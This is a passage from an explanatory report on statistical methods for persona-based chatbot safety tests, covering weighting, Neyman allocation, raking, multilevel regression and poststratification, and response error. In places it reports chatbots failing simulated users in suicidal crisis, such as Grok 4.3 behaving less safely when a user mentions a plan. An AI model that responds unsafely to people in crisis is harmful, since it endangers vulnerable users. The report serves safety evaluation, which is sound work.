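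So about two-thirds of the 300 conversations add nothing to the precision of the overall rate. For the pool of 90 at-risk personas and ten others, the effective sample size is 10.2, so weighting all 100 is hardly more precise than using the ten others alone. The extra at-risk personas are still useful for studying users at risk.

Kish's approximation assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome and that results vary equally within every cell. Spencer's *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* (2000) gives a version for outcomes related to the weights, as they usually are in safety tests. In the example, the 300 conversations actually give the precision of 124 random ones. Kish's figure can be much further off than this. Kalton and colleagues describe two regions with 80% and 20% of the population, where 5% and 50% of people have a certain characteristic. With 1,000 people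 sampled from each region, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 1,471, but the true figure is nearly 3,000 because the sample overrepresents the region where answers vary most. Kish's figure is useful for spotting uneven weights, but the standard error should come from the variance formula.

Reweighting the same 300 conversations gives an estimate for another population. If 60% of a companion app's users are in no distress, 35% are in moderate distress and 5% are in crisis, the weighted rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.35 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.7%. The effective sample size rises to 206 because this population is closer to the test's equal split.

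### Dividing the conversations among groups

The split of 100, 100 and 100 was a choice. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that the weighted average is unbiased (right on average over repeated tests) for any split that gives every group at least one case, provided the cases within each group are chosen at random. The split therefore affects only the average's precision.

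Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of conversations among the groups in the way that gives the most precise overall estimate. *TS-Neyman* (2026) states the rule: each group's sample size should be proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. For a group of size *W* with failure rate *p*, this product is *W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In the example, the products are 0.0965, 0.0066 and 0.0008, so the groups get about 279, 19 and 2 of the 300 conversations.

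| Conversations (none / moderate / crisis) | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, crisis rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 100 | 0.97 points | 4 points |
| 200 / 50 / 50 | 0.69 points | 6 points |
| 291 / 8 / 1 (proportional) | 0.62 points | 40 points |
| 279 / 19 / 2 (Neyman) | 0.60 points | 28 points |

Neyman allocation cuts the standard error from 0.97 to 0.60 points. Most of this gain comes from giving more conversations to the largest group, so proportional allocation is almost as good. Both provide almost no information about users in crisis. With two conversations and a true failure rate of 20%, there is a 64% chance of seeing no failures.

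Kalton and colleagues describe the same conflict in national surveys that also report on regions. If results vary by the same amount within each region, proportional samples give the most precise national figure, while equal samples give the most precise regional figures. They suggest a compromise between the two. In the table, a split of 200, 50 and 50 achieves three-quarters of Neyman allocation's improvement in the estimate of the overall rate. It raises the standard error of the crisis rate from 4 points to 6, compared with 28 under Neyman allocation.

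Neyman allocation also requires the failure rates, which the test is meant to measure. A pilot can provide estimates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a method for checking language models' outputs that starts with ten cases from each group and uses the results to divide the rest. Suppose a pilot for the example finds zero, one and two failures. Zero out of ten would imply that results in the no-distress group never vary, so the rule would give that group none of the remaining 270 conversations. The standard error would then be about 3 points, three times as large as with equal groups. To prevent this, the method adds half a failure to the failure count and one case to the total, so zero out of ten becomes 0.5/11, or 4.5%. The final split is then 267, 22 and 11, with a standard error of 0.61 points.

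*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that noise in a small pilot can make the result less precise than it would be with an equal split. TS-Neyman instead updates the allocation as results arrive. At each step, it randomly draws a plausible value for each group's variation, so a group with no failures so far can still get more conversations.

An evaluator can learn little about users in crisis from the overall failure rate, even a very precise one. Suppose a new version of the chatbot fails 40% of users in crisis instead of 20%, while its failure rate for users in no distress falls from 1% to 0.9%. The overall rate would drop from 1.18% to 1.12%, so the new version would look slightly better. Failures also differ in seriousness. A clumsy reply to someone who is well is much less serious than encouraging someone in crisis to harm themselves.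 An evaluator could count each crisis failure as, say, 50 ordinary ones, but crisis failures would then outweigh all the others combined, and the result would depend mostly on the choice of 50. It is better to report the rate for each level of distress alongside the overall rate, and to count serious failures separately from minor ones. This requires enough conversations with users in crisis, whatever their share of the population.

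### Raking when only the totals are available

An evaluator who has only separate totals, such as the share of users under 25 and the share in distress, can use raking. Raking adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeats until both match. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan proposed the procedure in 1940, and Fienberg's *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* gave a simple proof that it converges.

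Suppose half of a test's conversations are with users under 25, and distress is much more common among them than among older users. In the population, 30% are under 25 and 10% are in distress. The first step multiplies both younger cells by 30/50 and both older cells by 70/50. The age totals are now right, but users in distress still have 32% of the weight. The second step multiplies the distress cells by 10/32 and the others by 90/68, which makes the age totals wrong again, though by less than before.

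| Percentage of total weight | Under 25, no distress | Under 25, distress | 25 and over, no distress | 25 and over, distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test's own mix | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| After matching age | 12 | 18 | 56 | 14 |
| After matching distress | 15.9 | 5.6 | 74.1 | 4.4 |
| After matching age again | 22.2 | 7.8 | 66.1 | 3.9 |
| After matching distress again | 22.6 | 6.7 | 67.4 | 3.3 |
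| Final result | 23.2 | 6.8 | 66.8 | 3.2 |

Each final weight is an age factor multiplied by a distress factor. No factor applies to a specific combination of age and distress, so raking keeps the association between them that was in the test's mix. In that mix, the odds of being in distress were six times as high for the young as for the old, and they still are in the last row. In a persona test, that association comes from the designer, whereas in an opinion poll it comes from real people and is some evidence about the population.

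This matters if the chatbot handles certain combinations especially badly. Suppose again that it fails 40% of young users in distress, 10% of older users in distress and 1% of everyone else. The raked weights give an overall failure rate of 3.9%. If distress is actually more common among older users, with young users in distress making up 2% of the population and older ones 8%, the true rate is 2.5%. Raking overweights young users in distress by 4.8 percentage points. Distress raises the failure rate by 30 points more for young users than for older ones, so the error is 4.8% of 30, or 1.4 points.

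Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, showed that raking is one of a family of methods called calibration. These methods keep the weights as close as possible to the original ones while matching known totals, and they differ in how they measure closeness. The linear version, for example, minimises the sum of the squared changes in the weights, each divided by the original weight. Deville and Särndal found that with medium to large samples, the choice of measure has little effect on the precision of the estimate, and that calibrating to marginal totals often works almost as well as calibrating to full cell counts.

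Their result assumes that the sample's totals are already close to the population's, as they would be in a large random sample. In a stress test, the two are usually much further apart. In the example, the linear version gives young users in distress 4.8% of the weight, compared with 6.8% under raking, and produces an overall failure rate of 3.3%. Both methods match the totals exactly, so the totals can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth.

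An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by raking a survey of real users instead of the personas, then using the cell shares from the adjusted survey for ordinary poststratification. If good data exist on some combinations of characteristics, the evaluator can also use multilevel calibration, which *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) recommends for interactions that raking misses. This method works like raking but also approximately matches combinations, giving priority to the simpler ones.

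### Empty cells and extreme weights

Poststratification fails if a cell has users in the population but no conversations in the test, because there is no failure rate to multiply by the cell's share. Raking can hide this gap. If the test above had no young users in distress, raking would leave that cell at zero, because it only multiplies existing weights. It would assign all the weight for distress to older users, match both totals and give a failure rate of 1.9%, with no sign that a group was missing. An evaluator should therefore check for empty cells before weighting and, where possible, write personas to fill them.

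If the pool is fixed, the usual solution is to merge the empty or thin cell with a similar one. The two cells should have similar failure rates, because merging brings back composition error within the new cell. In the three-group example, merging moderate distress and acute crisis gives a cell with 200 conversations, a 13% failure rate and a 3% share of real users. The overall failure rate rises from 1.18% to 1.36% because half of the merged cell's conversations are with simulated users in crisis, compared with one in 15 of the real users it represents. Partial pooling estimates a thin cell partly from its own data and partly from other cells, which avoids the choice between merging cells and keeping them separate.

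Very large weights are a different problem, because a few conversations then decide the result. Pollsters often trim such weights by lowering any above a limit to that limit. According to Song and Hong, the rules for South Korean election polls allow weighting ratios between 0.7 and 1.5 for sex, age group and region. In the three-group example, each conversation with a user in no distress has 2.9 times the average weight, and each one with a user in crisis has 0.006 times the average.

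Trimming the weights works badly here. If an evaluator caps them at twice the average and spreads the excess over the other two groups in proportion to their shares, users in no distress count for 67% of the total instead of 97%, and the estimated failure rate rises from 1.18% to 2.98%. Kish's effective sample size improves from 106 to 185, but the real standard error rises slightly, to 1.00 points, because more of the weight now falls on groups whose results vary more. Trimming is useful when extreme weights are unrelated to the outcome. In a safety test, the largest weights may belong to ordinary users, whom evaluators deliberately undersample and whom the chatbot usually treats well. Running more conversations with those users is better than trimming their weights.

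Weights also become more extreme as an evaluator corrects for more characteristics. Suppose a test splits its users equally on a yes-or-no characteristic that divides the population 90/10. Correcting for it reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 1.64. Correcting for five such characteristics, unrelated to each other, reduces it by a factor of 1.64⁵, or about 12, so 300 conversations give only as much precision as about 25 unweighted ones. Yao and Tikhonov (2026), in *Post-stratified importance sampling*, discuss the same problem in statistical computing, where the sample required can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They warn that the usual standard error also becomes unreliable, because it depends on squared weights and a few extreme ones dominate it even more than they dominate the average. Borrowing from MRP, they use a regression to predict the outcome from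 the weight, then average these predictions over the target population.

### More personas or more runs

The calculations so far treat every conversation as independent, but evaluators often run each persona several times. Ten conversations with one persona don't represent ten users, because they show how much the chatbot's behaviour varies across conversations with that persona but not how much it varies between personas.

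Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give the variance of an average over *K* independently chosen personas, where *r* is now the number of runs for each, as

(*A* + *B*/*r*) / *K*

*A* is the variance between the personas' true failure rates, and *B* is the average variance between runs of the same persona. More runs per persona reduce only the second part, while more personas reduce both.

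For example, suppose the chatbot fails half of the personas in acute crisis 5% of the time and the other half 35% of the time. The average is 20%. Each persona's rate is 15 points from the average, so *A* = 0.15² = 0.0225. *B* is the average of 0.05 × 0.95 and 0.35 × 0.65, which is 0.1375. An evaluator can spend 100 conversations in several ways:

| Personas × runs | Standard error | Equivalent number of single-run personas |
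|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 4.0 points | 100 |
| 10 × 10 | 6.0 points | 44 |
| 1 × 100 | 15.5 points | 7 |

Ten runs of one persona give as much information as 4.4 users in this example, and an unlimited number of runs would give only as much as 7.1. Survey statisticians call this the clustering effect, which arises when interviewers visit several households in the same village. Kalton and colleagues say that clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the number of households per village and *ρ* measures how alike households in the same village are. For repeated runs, *ρ* is *A*/(*A* + *B*), here 0.14, so ten runs per persona multiply the variance by 2.27.

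Repeats can still be worthwhile if new personas are expensive to produce. Let *c*ₓ be the cost of creating a persona and *c*ᵣ the cost of one conversation. Hou and Wang show that the best number of runs per persona is

*r* = √(*B**c*ₓ / (*A**c*ᵣ))

If a persona costs $2 to write and check and a conversation costs $0.50, the formula gives 4.9 runs per persona in the example, or about five. A $450 budget then pays for 100 personas with five runs each, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The same budget would pay for 180 personas with one run each (3.0 points) or 64 with ten (2.4 points). If the evaluator takes personas from a large public collection at almost no cost, the formula gives one run per persona.

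An evaluator can calculate a cell's standard error without knowing *A* or *B* by averaging each persona's runs, finding the standard deviation of these averages within the cell, and dividing it by the square root of the number of personas. The square of this standard error replaces *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* in the variance of the poststratified rate.

These formulas apply when the personas represent a wider group of users. If the evaluator only wants to know how a chatbot treats those particular personas, the variation between them doesn't matter, and repeat conversations with the same persona are as useful as any others. MIRROR-Eval's result for GPT-5.5 at the ideation stage comes from 60 conversations with only six personas. The result is at least as precise for those six as 60 independent conversations would be. If the personas differed as much as those in the example, it would be only as precise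 as about 26 independent conversations for people with suicidal thoughts in general, and even that assumes the six were randomly selected.

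## Estimating groups with few conversations: MRP and small-area estimation

Poststratification needs a failure rate for every cell, but a detailed population table can have more cells than a test can fill. Five characteristics with four levels each produce 1,024 cells, so 2,000 conversations average only about two per cell, and many cells get none. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem with only three characteristics. Its sample of 5,000 hospital patients includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and six Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by race, age and gender produced 32 groups, a quarter of which had fewer than ten people.

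If an analyst estimates each cell from its own conversations alone, a cell with two conversations can only have an estimated failure rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Giving every cell the overall average would remove the noise from small samples, but also all the real differences between groups. Partial pooling combines the two estimates, giving more weight to a cell's own data when there is more of it. Small-area estimation is the family of methods that work this way, named after the small places, such as towns and counties, for which statisticians needed figures.

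### Partial pooling in one cell

In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a version of partial pooling for estimating incomes in small places. It starts with a regression that predicts each cell's rate from its characteristics, then averages this prediction with the cell's own rate:

estimate = *g* × own rate + (1 − *g*) × prediction

The weight on the cell's own data is *g* = *T* / (*T* + *V*). *V* is the sampling variance of the cell's own rate, which shrinks as the number of conversations grows. *T* is the between-cell variance, which measures how far the cells' true rates typically lie from their predicted rates.

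Suppose a chatbot fails in four of ten conversations with women over 65 in acute distress, and the regression predicts 15% for this cell. If true rates typically differ from predictions by 5 percentage points, *T* is 0.05² = 0.0025. *V* is 0.4 × 0.6 / 10 = 0.024. The weight and the estimate are then

*g* = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.024) = 0.094

0.094 × 40% + 0.906 × 15% = 17.4%

The ten conversations move the estimate only slightly. This may seem to ignore an alarming result, but a cell with a true rate of 15% produces four or more failures in ten about 5% of the time. A test with 100 such cells would have about five of these results by chance. If the prediction and *T* are right, the standard error of the pooled estimate is 4.8 points, compared with 15.5 for the cell's own rate. With more conversations and the same 40% failure rate, the cell's own data count for more:

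| Conversations in the cell | Weight on its own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.0% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 17.4% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 27.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 37.8% |

Analysts estimate *T* from the results. Suppose many cells have 50 conversations each and predictions of about 15%, and their observed rates vary around the predictions with a variance of 0.0050. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 / 50, or about 0.0025. The remaining 0.0025 is the estimate of *T*.

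The formula for *V* doesn't work in cells with no failures. Zero failures in ten conversations gives a *V* of zero and a *g* of 1, so the estimate would be exactly 0%, whatever the failure rates in the other cells. Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by assuming that individual outcomes have the same variance in every group, and estimating that variance from all the groups together. If that variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, a cell with ten conversations has a *V* of 0.01275 and a *g* of 0.16. Zero failures then gives an estimate of 12.5%, and four failures gives 19.1%.

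### The steps of MRP

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) applies partial pooling to individual conversations instead of cell rates, so it can handle cells with no failures or no conversations. It has four steps.

The analyst first fits a multilevel logistic regression, which adds up the effects of a user's characteristics on the log-odds scale. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the failure rate divided by the success rate, so a failure rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 1% has −4.6. This scale keeps every predicted failure rate between 0% and 100%. "Multilevel" means that the model treats the effects of, say, the four age groups as draws from a common distribution and estimates its spread from the data. If the chatbot treats all ages much the same, the estimated spread is small and the model pulls all four effects close to zero. The user's guide to Stan,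 a widely used statistics program, recommends multilevel models because they help to determine how much of this pooling to apply.

The second step is to predict a failure rate for every cell in the population table. Suppose the baseline log-odds of failure are −3.0, acute distress adds 1.5, being under 25 adds 0.3, and the combination adds another 0.2. The total is −1.0, which corresponds to a failure rate of 27%. If the test had no users under 25 in acute distress, it would contain no evidence about the extra 0.2, so the model would estimate that term as zero. The predicted log-odds would then be −1.2, a failure rate of 23%, with a wider margin of error.

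The third step is ordinary poststratification, with the predicted rates in place of the observed ones.

The fourth step is to calculate the margin of error. Bayesian software produces thousands of plausible sets of effects, called posterior draws, instead of a single best set. The analyst repeats the second and third steps for every draw. Three draws might look like this, using the population shares from the earlier example with three levels of distress (97%, 2.8% and 0.2%):

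| Draw | None | Moderate | Acute crisis | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 5% | 18% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 7% | 25% | 1.51% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 6% | 17% | 1.17% |

With 4,000 draws there are 4,000 weighted rates, and the middle 95% of them give the 95% interval. Calculating the rate separately for each draw accounts for correlated errors between cells. If the model overestimates the effect of distress, it does so for every age group, and a formula that treated the cells as independent would make the interval too narrow.

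Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, applied all four steps to the 2024 US presidential election. They had 22,061 voters and a table with 120 cells in each of 436 congressional districts, so there was fewer than one voter for every two cells. Their model included age, gender, race, education, region, the previous election's result and an effect for each district. They weighted the predictions by the expected number of voters in each cell and computed the intervals from 500 posterior draws.

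### A model for a safety evaluation

In a poll, each answer comes from one person. The outcome of a persona test also depends on the scenario, the language model that plays the user and the judge. A model for such a test could be

log-odds of failure = baseline + age + distress + intent + age × distress + distress × intent + persona + scenario + simulator + judge

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions, which let the effect of distress vary with age or intent. The persona term covers differences in results between personas in the same cell. The evaluator either fits a separate model for each chatbot or adds a chatbot effect and holds it fixed at the chatbot being evaluated. When predicting results for the cells, the evaluator has to decide how to handle each of the other terms.

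| Term | Treatment in the prediction |
|---|---|
| Age, distress, intent and their interactions | Set to each cell's values, then weight by the population table |
| Persona | Average over the variation between personas |
| Scenario | Average, weighted by how common each scenario is |
| Simulator | Average, and also report each simulator separately |
| Judge | Hold fixed at a chosen standard |

Setting the persona term to zero gives the failure rate for the middle persona in a cell, which can differ from the average over all its personas. If the personas' log-odds of failure vary around −3 with a standard deviation of 1, the middle persona meets a failure 4.7% of the time, but the average is 6.9%, because the worst-treated personas raise the average by more than the best-treated ones lower it. The persona term also prevents ten runs of one persona from counting as ten separate users. *LearnLM*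 (2024), a report on Google's tutoring models, similarly used hierarchical regressions because each person who played a learner talked to every system several times.

Scenarios need their own shares in the population table, alongside age and distress, if some are much more common than others. Without these shares, the average describes only the scenarios the designer chose.

Simulators are harder to deal with because no real user is a language model. Averaging over three simulators makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one of them, but all three may differ from people in the same way. Judges pose a different problem, because averaging a lenient judge with a strict one gives a failure rate that doesn't match anyone's standard. It is better to choose a standard, such as the ratings of clinicians who score a sample of the conversations, and use the model to predict how they would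 have scored the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a similar statistical framework for assessing the reliability of automated judges while answering the evaluation's main question.

The test's design determines whether the model can separate these effects. SIM-VAIL replaced the simulated user and the judge at the same time, so the two averages cannot show which replacement made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look worse. Having every judge score conversations from every simulator solves this, and it takes fairly little extra work because several judges can score the same transcript. An evaluator may also want an interaction between judge and distress, because a single judge effect cannot capture a judge that reacts more strongly to explicit talk of a plan, as MIRROR-Eval's may have done. With only two or three simulators or judges, the data provide little information about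 how much simulators or judges vary in general, so giving each one an ordinary, unpooled effect is safer.

### The record in opinion polling

Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little introduced the method in *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (1997). Their hierarchical model could use many more cells than earlier methods. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, tested it on national polls from the 1988 and 1992 US presidential elections. They compared its estimates of each state's vote with the actual results, and it did better than the models political scientists commonly used. In a 2007 review, Gelman explained that ordinary regression is not enough because correcting a sample properly can require many interactions, and these make the adjusted results highly variable unless the model pools them.

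MRP's most famous success used a 2012 poll of Xbox players, who were very different from the electorate. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, write that MRP produced good state-level forecasts of that year's presidential election from this extremely large but unrepresentative sample. They suspect that the sample's size was a big part of the reason, and note that other successes used smaller but better samples. A persona test with a few hundred conversations doesn't have the advantage of size.

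A broader test gave more mixed results. In 2013, Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton examined MRP on 89 political issues and found that its advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample, according to Kim (2026) in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*. MRP can also work well with small samples. In Kim's own study of Korean media use, MRP with 100 respondents was about as accurate as separate estimates for each group with roughly 400.

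Weak predictors remove most of the benefit of partial pooling. In the cell with ten conversations, the predictions were typically within 5 points of the truth, and pooling reduced the standard error from 15.5 points to 4.8. If weaker predictors gave predictions that were typically 15 points off, *T* would be 0.0225, the weight on the cell's own data would rise to 0.48, and pooling would reduce the standard error only to 10.8 points. For an empty cell, the typical error would be the full 15 points. Even with weak predictors, pooling isn't harmful as long as *T* reflects how weak they are.

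How a place voted last time is one of the best predictors in election models, which is why Metrick and Wang included it. A chatbot evaluator could similarly use each cell's failure rate with the chatbot's previous version. Cerina and Duch warn that MRP can be extremely sensitive to the choice of these group-level predictors, so an evaluator should try several and see whether the estimates change.

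Another improvement is to tell the model how the groups are ordered. A standard multilevel model pulls the effect for people aged 35 to 44 towards the average of all age groups, whereas a structured prior pulls it towards the effects for neighbouring age groups. Cerina and Duch adopted this approach after Yuxiang Gao and colleagues showed that it made MRP more accurate. It suits age well, but may not suit levels of distress. In MIRROR-Eval, Grok 4.3 behaved much less safely at the planning stage than at the ideation stage, while GPT-5.5 behaved more safely at the planning stage. If a chatbot's behaviour changes abruptly once a user mentions a plan, a prior that assumes gradual change will smooth out the jump in any cell with little data.

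### Multilevel models in AI evaluation

AI researchers already use partial pooling to compare groups. Herlihy and colleagues tested several methods on a system that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. They treated the system's performance on 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth, then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 to see how closely each method could estimate that performance in 32 groups. Two classical pooling methods, one of them essentially the Fay–Herriot formula with the same prediction for every group, were much more accurate than separate estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Herlihy and colleagues' own method, a regression that shrinks unneeded effects towards zero, did about as well overall and tended to be best in the small groups.

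They also tested whether performance differed between groups and found no detectable differences in the system's false negative rate, the share of returning patients it failed to flag. Because the margins of error were too wide, they rightly did not conclude that the system treats all groups equally on this measure. Safety evaluators need the same caution because partial pooling makes groups look more alike when data are scarce, so a chart of similar pooled estimates is weak evidence that a chatbot treats everyone the same.

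*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) applied a multilevel model to the people who judge conversations. A pool of 252 raters from the US and India labelled 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, with at least 60 raters per conversation. The model had an effect for every rater and every conversation, so it could separate a rater's strictness from a conversation's safety.

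Neither gender nor ethnicity had a clear effect on its own, but the combination did. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more safety problems than men, while among East Asian raters they reported fewer. East Asian women were roughly half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe. A model without interactions would have averaged these opposite differences into a small overall effect of gender. Some groups were tiny (only ten raters were Indigenous), and adding the interactions improved the model's fit only slightly, so the individual estimates are less certain than the general pattern. For a persona test, this means that fixing the judge as "human raters" is not specific enough, because the failure rate depends on the raters' demographics.

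The closest thing to a general tool is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute. The paper describes multilevel models for AI test results and provides software for fitting them. HiBayES is designed for tests with little data, including those with fewer than 20 results per task, because running an advanced agent on one task can cost hundreds of dollars.

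In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the questions is 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The multilevel model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at about two-thirds, which they describe as the intuitive result. This estimate doesn't depend on how many questions each domain has, but weighting the domains equally is also arbitrary. For a customer whose requests are 90% coding and 10% reasoning, the relevant figure is 0.9 × 47% + 0.1 × 84% = 51%. Weighting each domain by its share of the population, in this case the customer's requests, is the poststratification step (the "P") in MRP.

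The example also shows why analysts need to check their priors, the assumptions that a Bayesian model starts from. The model's prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but the two domains were 1.8 apart. The data easily outweighed the prior because there were thousands of questions, but with only 20 per domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates much closer together.

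Nobody appears to have published a full MRP of a persona-based safety evaluation, from the multilevel model to the population table. Two studies come close, but they use MRP with language models to measure public opinion rather than a chatbot's behaviour. *PoSSUM* (2025) uses a language model to infer survey answers from social-media users' profiles, then applies MRP to estimate national and state opinion. It treats quotas it could not fill as cells with missing answers. Kim reports that Gordon and colleagues put simulated survey respondents through the same MRP procedure as real ones, and that this did not remove the remaining errors in the simulated answers.

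### How pooled estimates go wrong

The most serious risk for a safety test is that partial pooling hides a group that the chatbot treats badly. Suppose the true failure rate for women over 65 in acute distress is 40%, the same as in the ten conversations. The pooled estimate of 17.4% is then less than half the true rate. Even 100 conversations with 40 failures would raise it only to 27.8%, because a *T* of 0.0025 implies that a true rate 25 points above its prediction is almost impossible. Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average across cells, but that matters little if the one bad cell contains the people most at risk.

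Metrick and Wang's election estimates are a real example of over-smoothing. When two districts differed by 10 points in their actual Republican vote, the uncorrected MRP estimates differed by only about 6.5 points on average. They attribute this narrowing to partial pooling. They could measure and correct it because they had every district's true result from an earlier election. Comparable data are rarely available for chatbot failures.

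An evaluator can reduce this risk by reporting each cell's raw count next to its pooled estimate and running more conversations wherever the two differ widely. Another 90 conversations with women over 65 in acute distress would show whether the four failures were due to chance. The evaluator can also allow for rare outliers by replacing the usual normal distribution of cell effects with one that has heavier tails. This model pulls moderate differences towards the prediction but leaves large, well-supported ones mostly unchanged.

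Omitted interactions cause a different kind of error. The chatbot from earlier examples fails 40% of young users in distress, 10% of older users in distress and 1% of everyone else. If a test includes every group except young users in distress, a model without an interaction between age and distress will predict a 10% failure rate for the missing group, because age makes no difference among users who are not in distress. Including the interaction would at least widen the interval around that prediction, but only conversations with young users in distress can show that the rate is 40%.

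Leaving out the interaction can distort results even when every group has data. Suppose the test has 100 conversations with each of the four groups, and the failures match the true rates exactly. An ordinary logistic regression without an interaction gives these estimates:

| Group | True rate | Estimate without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25, distress | 40% | 39.3% |
| 25 and over, distress | 10% | 10.7% |
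| Under 25, no distress | 1% | 1.7% |
| 25 and over, no distress | 1% | 0.3% |

The estimates for users in distress are nearly right. But the model also applies the age gap to users who are well, and estimates a failure rate more than five times as high for the young people among them, when there is actually no difference. Most real users are well, so the error affects nearly everyone in the population table. Five characteristics with four levels each give 160 two-way combinations, too many for an ordinary regression on a few hundred conversations. A multilevel model can include them all because it keeps each combination's effect near zero unless the data support it.

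MRP also cannot correct for a characteristic that is missing from both the model and the table. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, demonstrated this with census records of about 1.5 million Californians in 281 areas. They simulated opt-in surveys in which people's chance of taking part depended partly on their income, then estimated the share of people with public health coverage in each area. Their models included age, race and sex but not income.

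| Bias of the raw sample | Typical error of MRP | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 3.5 points | 78% |
| −6 points | 5.7 points | 38% |
| −19 points | 17.7 points | 0% |

These figures are for one of the two versions of MRP tested, and the other did similarly. Separate estimates from a small random sample, with about 26 people per area, had a typical error of 13.5 points. With mild or moderate bias, MRP was far more accurate than these separate estimates, but its intervals were much too narrow. The opt-in samples had about 74,000 people each, which narrowed the intervals but did not correct the bias. A persona test could have the same problem if, for example, its personas state their distress much more openly than real users do and the variables don't include openness.

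An evaluator can check a model by hiding a cell that has plenty of conversations, predicting its failure rate from the other cells, and comparing the prediction with the actual rate. Kim did this for each of 14 groups in the Korean survey. A large miss points to a missing interaction or weak predictors. The check does not detect a bias that affects every cell equally, since the hidden cell has it too. It also requires some cells with enough conversations to give a reliable rate on their own. At least one of them should contain high-risk users, because accurate predictions for users who are doing fine don't show that the model can predict failure rates for people in crisis.

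## What weighting cannot repair: the assumption that personas behave like people

Poststratification and MRP give each cell its correct share of the population, but the failure rate within each cell still comes from simulated users. If a chatbot fails 10% of the personas in a cell but would fail 20% of the real people they represent, the weighted estimate uses 10%. This is response error, which occurs when personas behave differently from the people in their cell.

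### Two errors that can cancel

Hou and Wang separate response error from composition error with a little algebra. As before, let *w* be a cell's share of the test, *W* its share of the population and *r* the failure rate among its personas. Let *h* be the failure rate among the real people in the cell. The test's plain average is the sum of *wr* over all cells, and the true rate is the sum of *Wh*. Adding and subtracting the sum of *Wr* gives

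plain average − true rate = sum of (*w* − *W*)*r* + sum of *W*(*r* − *h*)

The first sum is the composition error and the second is the response error. Poststratification replaces *w* with *W*, which makes the first sum zero and leaves the second unchanged.

In Hou and Wang's example, the simulation has too many members of group 1 and overstates the rate in both groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall rate |
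|---|---|---|---|
| Real people: share | 50% | 50% | |
| Real people: rate | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Simulation: share | 70% | 30% | |
| Simulation: rate | 40% | 80% | 52% |
| Simulation weighted to the real shares | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The composition error is 0.2 × 40 − 0.2 × 80 = −8 percentage points, and the response error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = +10 points. The plain average is only 2 points too high because the two errors nearly cancel. Weighting removes the composition error but not the response error, so the weighted average is 10 points too high.

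Weighting makes an estimate worse whenever the composition error and the response error have opposite signs and the composition error is less than twice the size of the response error. In the earlier test with three levels of distress, the plain average was 9.0% and the weighted rate was 1.18%. The weighted rate is less accurate than the plain average if the true rate is above 5.1%, the midpoint between them. Real users would then have to meet failures more than four times as often as the weighted rate predicts.

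The possibility that the two errors cancel is a poor reason to leave personas unweighted. The cancellation depends on the mix of personas in the test and on the chatbot, so the next version of the chatbot can undo it without anyone noticing. Weighting the results leaves the evaluator with one unknown error instead of two.

A survey by Andrew Gordon and colleagues at the online survey platform Prolific comes close to isolating response error. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, they questioned a politically representative sample of 996 Americans about politics and consumer matters, then had language models play the same 996 people, so the mix of personas matched the human sample from the start. Personas built from demographic details produced roughly three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the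 model for the overall distribution without personas. Gordon describes the personas as collapsing onto stereotyped answers. Adding the participants' interview transcripts halved the loss of variety, but the results still did not beat the estimate without personas.

Asking each persona for the probability of every answer, instead of a single choice, cut the error by 35–48%. MRP, in Gordon's words, "couldn't touch what remained". The error split would lead us to expect this, because correcting the mix does little when it is already right. Prolific supplies human participants to researchers, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The study measured opinions, and an unrealistic persona may affect a chatbot's failure rate less.

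### What a weighted persona estimate assumes

A weighted estimate equals the true rate, apart from chance, if four assumptions hold:

| Assumption | How an evaluator can check it |
|---|---|
| Every cell has personas | Count them and compare their range with the cell's |
| The population shares are right | Compare several sources, as far as they exist |
| Within each cell, the chatbot fails personas and people at the same average rate | Obtain outcomes from real people |
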